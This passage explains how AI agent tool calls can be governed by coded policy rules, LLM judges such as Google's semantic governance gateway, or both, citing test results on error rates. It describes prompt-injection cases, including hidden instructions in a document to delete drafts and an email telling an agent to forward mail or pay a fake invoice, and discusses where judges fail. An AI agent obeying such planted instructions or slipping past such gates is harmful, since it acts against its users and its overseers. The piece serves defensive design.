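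Back-translation also can't settle a sentence that has two defensible readings. In the *NOMOS* airline tests without a gate, 66.3% of the agent's changes broke the coded policy if the customer had to confirm each one separately, but 36.8% did if one confirmation could cover several. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which describes another system for turning policies into rules, warns that ambiguous language can produce wrong rules and concludes that people still need to oversee the translation when the stakes are high.

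### Developers who switch the rules off

Mondl and colleagues report from field tests that people in high-stakes settings tend to write policies that are too restrictive. If the rules are so narrow that the agent can't do its job, developers disable the protection entirely. The researchers give no numbers on how often this happens, but OpenAI similarly found that repeated interruptions led some Codex users to switch to full access.

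A company might therefore be safer with ten rules that people tolerate than with 39 that block nearly every change to a record. It also helps if developers can remove one bad rule without turning off the whole gate.

### Three ways to apply the same policy

Even if people agree on the rules, it might still matter whether a program or a model applies them. *ToolGuardian* compares three ways of applying one security policy to the same facts: logic rules, a handwritten program that relies partly on risk scores, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with the policy in its prompt.

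The first test was to decide which of 16 tools an agent should be allowed to use. Eight were harmless, and eight were altered copies with hidden malicious behaviour. Given the tools' descriptions and records of what they did in trial runs, all three methods judged 14 tools correctly. They rejected six of the malicious ones and admitted the other two with restrictions. When the experimenters added facts from the source code, the results were mixed:

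| Method | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic rules | 7 | 2 |
| Handwritten program | 8 | 5 |
| Model | 7 | 2 |

The logic rules rejected some harmless tools, including one that lets an agent control a terminal. That tool can run programs and capture the screen, which looks dangerous but is its purpose. Because the rules are deterministic, they would reject it every time for the same reason. That doesn't help the tool's users, but it does make the mistake easy to trace and correct.

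The second test had 20 cases in which an agent tried to use a tool for a particular task, and all three methods got every case right. The experimenters had designed the cases together with the rules, so the perfect scores mainly show that the rules worked as intended. When they removed the explicit rules from the model's prompt but left the facts, the model got only 15 cases right, with four false blocks and one miss. The handwritten program missed four dangerous cases without its rules about combinations of steps. In these small tests, having clear rules affected accuracy more than which method applied them.

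### Google's model judge

Google's semantic governance policies, which were in preview in November 2026, are written in plain English and not translated into code. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, an administrator might write that the agent must not process refunds above $75. When the agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway intercepts it and sends it to a judge, along with the rules, the list of tools, the user's request and the conversation so far.

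The judge allows a call only if it fits what the user asked for and follows the rules. If a user asks for a summary of their calendar and the agent's model proposes sending an email, the call should fail the first check. If a customer asks for an $89 refund that the rules don't allow, a call to issue it should fail the second. When a call fails either check, the gateway replaces it with a denial and a reason, which the agent can pass on to the user.

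*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of an agent for a finance team. The agent's only rule is that quarterly results may go only to company addresses until they are public. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and denies one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a planning document containing hidden instructions to delete the team's draft forecasts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

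### What a judge can cover

The deletion shows the main reason to use a judge. Code would have stopped it only if someone had thought to restrict deletions, and no one can list everything an agent might do that its user doesn't want. The judge's check against the user's request needs no rules. It might have caught something like the Medicare intrusion, which was hard to describe in advance but plainly wasn't part of a health research task.

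A judge can also apply rules that no longer serve their purpose once they are made exact. It could allow both the chart with 180 blood sugar results and the lookup of kidney tests for the ibuprofen question, because it can consider what each request requires. It could also enforce the airline's rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues found only a crude substitute for that rule in code.

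Some evidence suggests that model judges do better than coded rules when the danger of an action lies in the intent behind it. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a gate that combines rules with a model judge, reports a test made up mostly of attacks of this kind. Coded rules classified 48.1% of the cases correctly, while four model judges classified between 83.6% and 85.2% correctly and blocked almost no harmless actions.

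### Errors that no proof can exclude

Pogorelec quotes Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat acknowledging that the company's judge offers no guarantee: "Because verdicts come from an LLM, which is probabilistic, they may vary." Even after reading the $75 rule, an auditor can't prove that the judge will apply it to the next refund.

Error rates depend heavily on the judge and the task. In *PROBE* (2026), two of the researchers checked a judge's verdicts on four policies that are hard to put into code. The judge found violations in 77% of 207 instances, while the researchers found them in 20%. It wrongly flagged 121 instances, nearly three quarters of the acceptable ones, and missed four violations. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports the opposite problem, with Gemini 3 Flash missing 12 of 27 safety violations that fixed code had detected from the arguments of tool calls, even though the judge could read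 both the calls and the code that checks them. Both judges graded finished runs, but a judge guarding a live run has to make the same kind of decision.

The check against the user's request is also less reliable when the request is vague. In another of Google's examples, a user tells an agent to read new emails each morning and "process what you can". An email then instructs the agent to forward all incoming mail to a stranger. The judge should deny this, but the broad request gives it little basis for doing so, and it might well allow a subtler instruction, such as one to pay a fake invoice.

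The judge has practical limits too. It doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes them. It must also be given the facts a rule depends on, so the finance team would have to put the date of the earnings release in the agent's instructions. Each check also uses a model. In a sample log entry from Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, approving one refund took 1,859 tokens.

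Some of Google's suggested uses are poor jobs for a judge. Comparing a refund with $75 takes one line of code.

### Using code and a judge together

Google recommends using the judge alongside other controls, such as access permissions and network security. The simplest combination requires a call to pass the code first and then the judge. If the code denies a call, the call cannot run, even if the judge would wrongly allow it, provided the usual conditions for a gate hold. But the judge can wrongly block calls that the code correctly allowed.

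A company can limit those false blocks by letting the code return one of three answers, "allow", "deny" or "unsure", and asking the judge only about the unsure cases:

call c runs ⇔ code(c) = allow, or (code(c) = unsure and judge(c) = allow)

In the shop, the code would deny an $80 refund that a supervisor hasn't approved and allow a $30 refund for a parcel the courier has recorded as lost. If a customer wants $30 back because a lamp looks worse than it did in the photo, the code would leave the decision to the judge. If the judge gets it wrong, the shop loses at most $30 or annoys one customer.

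This arrangement gives two guarantees. A call that the code denies never runs, and the judge never blocks a call that the code allows. The calls that the code leaves to the judge have no guarantee, and the company can only measure how often the judge is wrong about them. Suppose the judge wrongly blocks 5% of permitted calls. It would block 50 of 1,000 permitted calls if it checked them all, but only about five if the code had already decided 900 of them. The real number would probably be somewhat higher, because the calls left for the judge are the difficult ones.

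Both guarantees depend on whose verdict is final. If a judge can overrule a denial by the code, for example because a customer tells a moving story, the first guarantee no longer holds. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), an earlier paper on the gate that combines rules and a judge, avoids this by always keeping the stricter of the two verdicts. The judge receives only cases that the rules flag as doubtful, and if it is unavailable, a person reviews the action.

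In the later *AgentTrust* paper, the judge intervenes only when it is confident. On a set of 630 actions, adding the judge reduced the miss rate from 6.1% with rules alone to 0.9%, while the false-block rate stayed at 2.1%. Yang had apparently adjusted the rules after testing them on the same set, so both rates could be higher on new actions.

A judge can also help people write better rules. Google offers a dry-run mode in which the judge records its verdicts and reasons but blocks nothing. If the log shows fifty correct denials for the same reason, the rule behind them probably belongs in code. If the denials were mistakes, an administrator can reword the plain-language rule before it stops anyone's work.
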